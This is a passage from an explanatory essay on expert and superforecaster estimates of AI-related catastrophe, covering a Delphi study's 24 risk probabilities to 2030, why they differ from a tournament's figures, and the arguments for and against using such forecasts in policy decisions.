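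For 18 of the 24 risks, the average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10% if governments and companies carried on as before. With practical, cost-effective precautions, five risks were still above 10% and all 24 above 5%. These were among the most severe:

| Risk | As before | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
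| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

In the tournament, the AI experts' figure for catastrophe by 2030 was 0.35%, about one-sixtieth of the first figure in the table. Most of the difference probably comes from how the two studies defined catastrophe. The tournament counted only events that killed more than 800 million people. The Delphi study counted any event that caused one million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or an equally grave harm to something like democracy. Carlsmith puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion, so damage on the scale of that one hurricane would have met the Delphi study's definition.

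The 24 probabilities can't simply be combined. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. If the risks all tended to happen together, the chance could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the most likely risk. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the combined chance, and they warn that the risks are probably correlated. Some of the risks also overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon would fit both of the first two rows.

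The forecasts will be hard to judge even in 2030. The absence of a catastrophe by then would be fairly strong evidence against the experts if the risks are independent, but weak evidence if they rise and fall together.

The ranking gives limited information because the four risks in the table practically tied, scoring between 3.47 and 3.49 on the study's five-point severity scale. The order also changed with the question. Excessive reliance on AI ranked 20th by severity, but 8th when all the experts named the three risks that worried them most.

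Saeri and colleagues told the experts what to assume about precautions, but not about new models. One expert may have imagined today's chatbots in wider use, and another a system that can do research by itself. The average of their estimates doesn't show how much harm would come from existing systems and how much from future ones, and the split could differ for each of the 24 risks.

### Whether the numbers are worth having

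Critics of forecasts for 2100 object that no comparable event has ever happened. A forecaster can estimate the risk of an earthquake from past earthquakes, but has to choose what to compare advanced AI with, and the concerned and sceptical groups chose very different things. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) points out that technical progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been impressively regular, even though single breakthroughs are hard to predict. That supports forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but there is no similar pattern for predicting what happens when machines surpass people.

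Critics also object that the forecasters get no feedback. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that had answers within about two years, and people who never learn whether they were right have little chance to improve. Defenders reply that questions that resolve sooner can supply some feedback. The next group of tournament questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find more informative questions, and collected 75. This is worthwhile, but if the best early test closes a twentieth of the disagreement, most of it will remain after 2030.

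Supporters of these forecasts argue that decisions about AI can't wait for better evidence, and that people who refuse to state a probability still act as if they had one. Carlsmith offers his figures mainly because a phrase like "significant risk" hides disagreement. Two people could both use it while one means 0.12% and the other 20%. The tournament and the later exchange revealed a difference of that size, and showed that it had little to do with when people expected powerful AI to arrive. But a precise figure can make readers more confident than its author is, and "5%" is easier to repeat than a range from 1% to 40%.

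Some decisions do not depend on settling the disagreement. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the dangers to humanity, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. Many of the sceptics in the later exchange thought even their own low estimates were worryingly high.

Decisions about more drastic measures depend on the size of the risk. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction by 2100. Among the roughly eight billion people alive today, it would save 160 million lives on average if the risk is 20%, and about one million if it is 0.12%. Either figure would justify paying for better safety tests. But a halt to AI development that delayed new medicines for a decade might look sensible at 20% and harmful at 0.12%.
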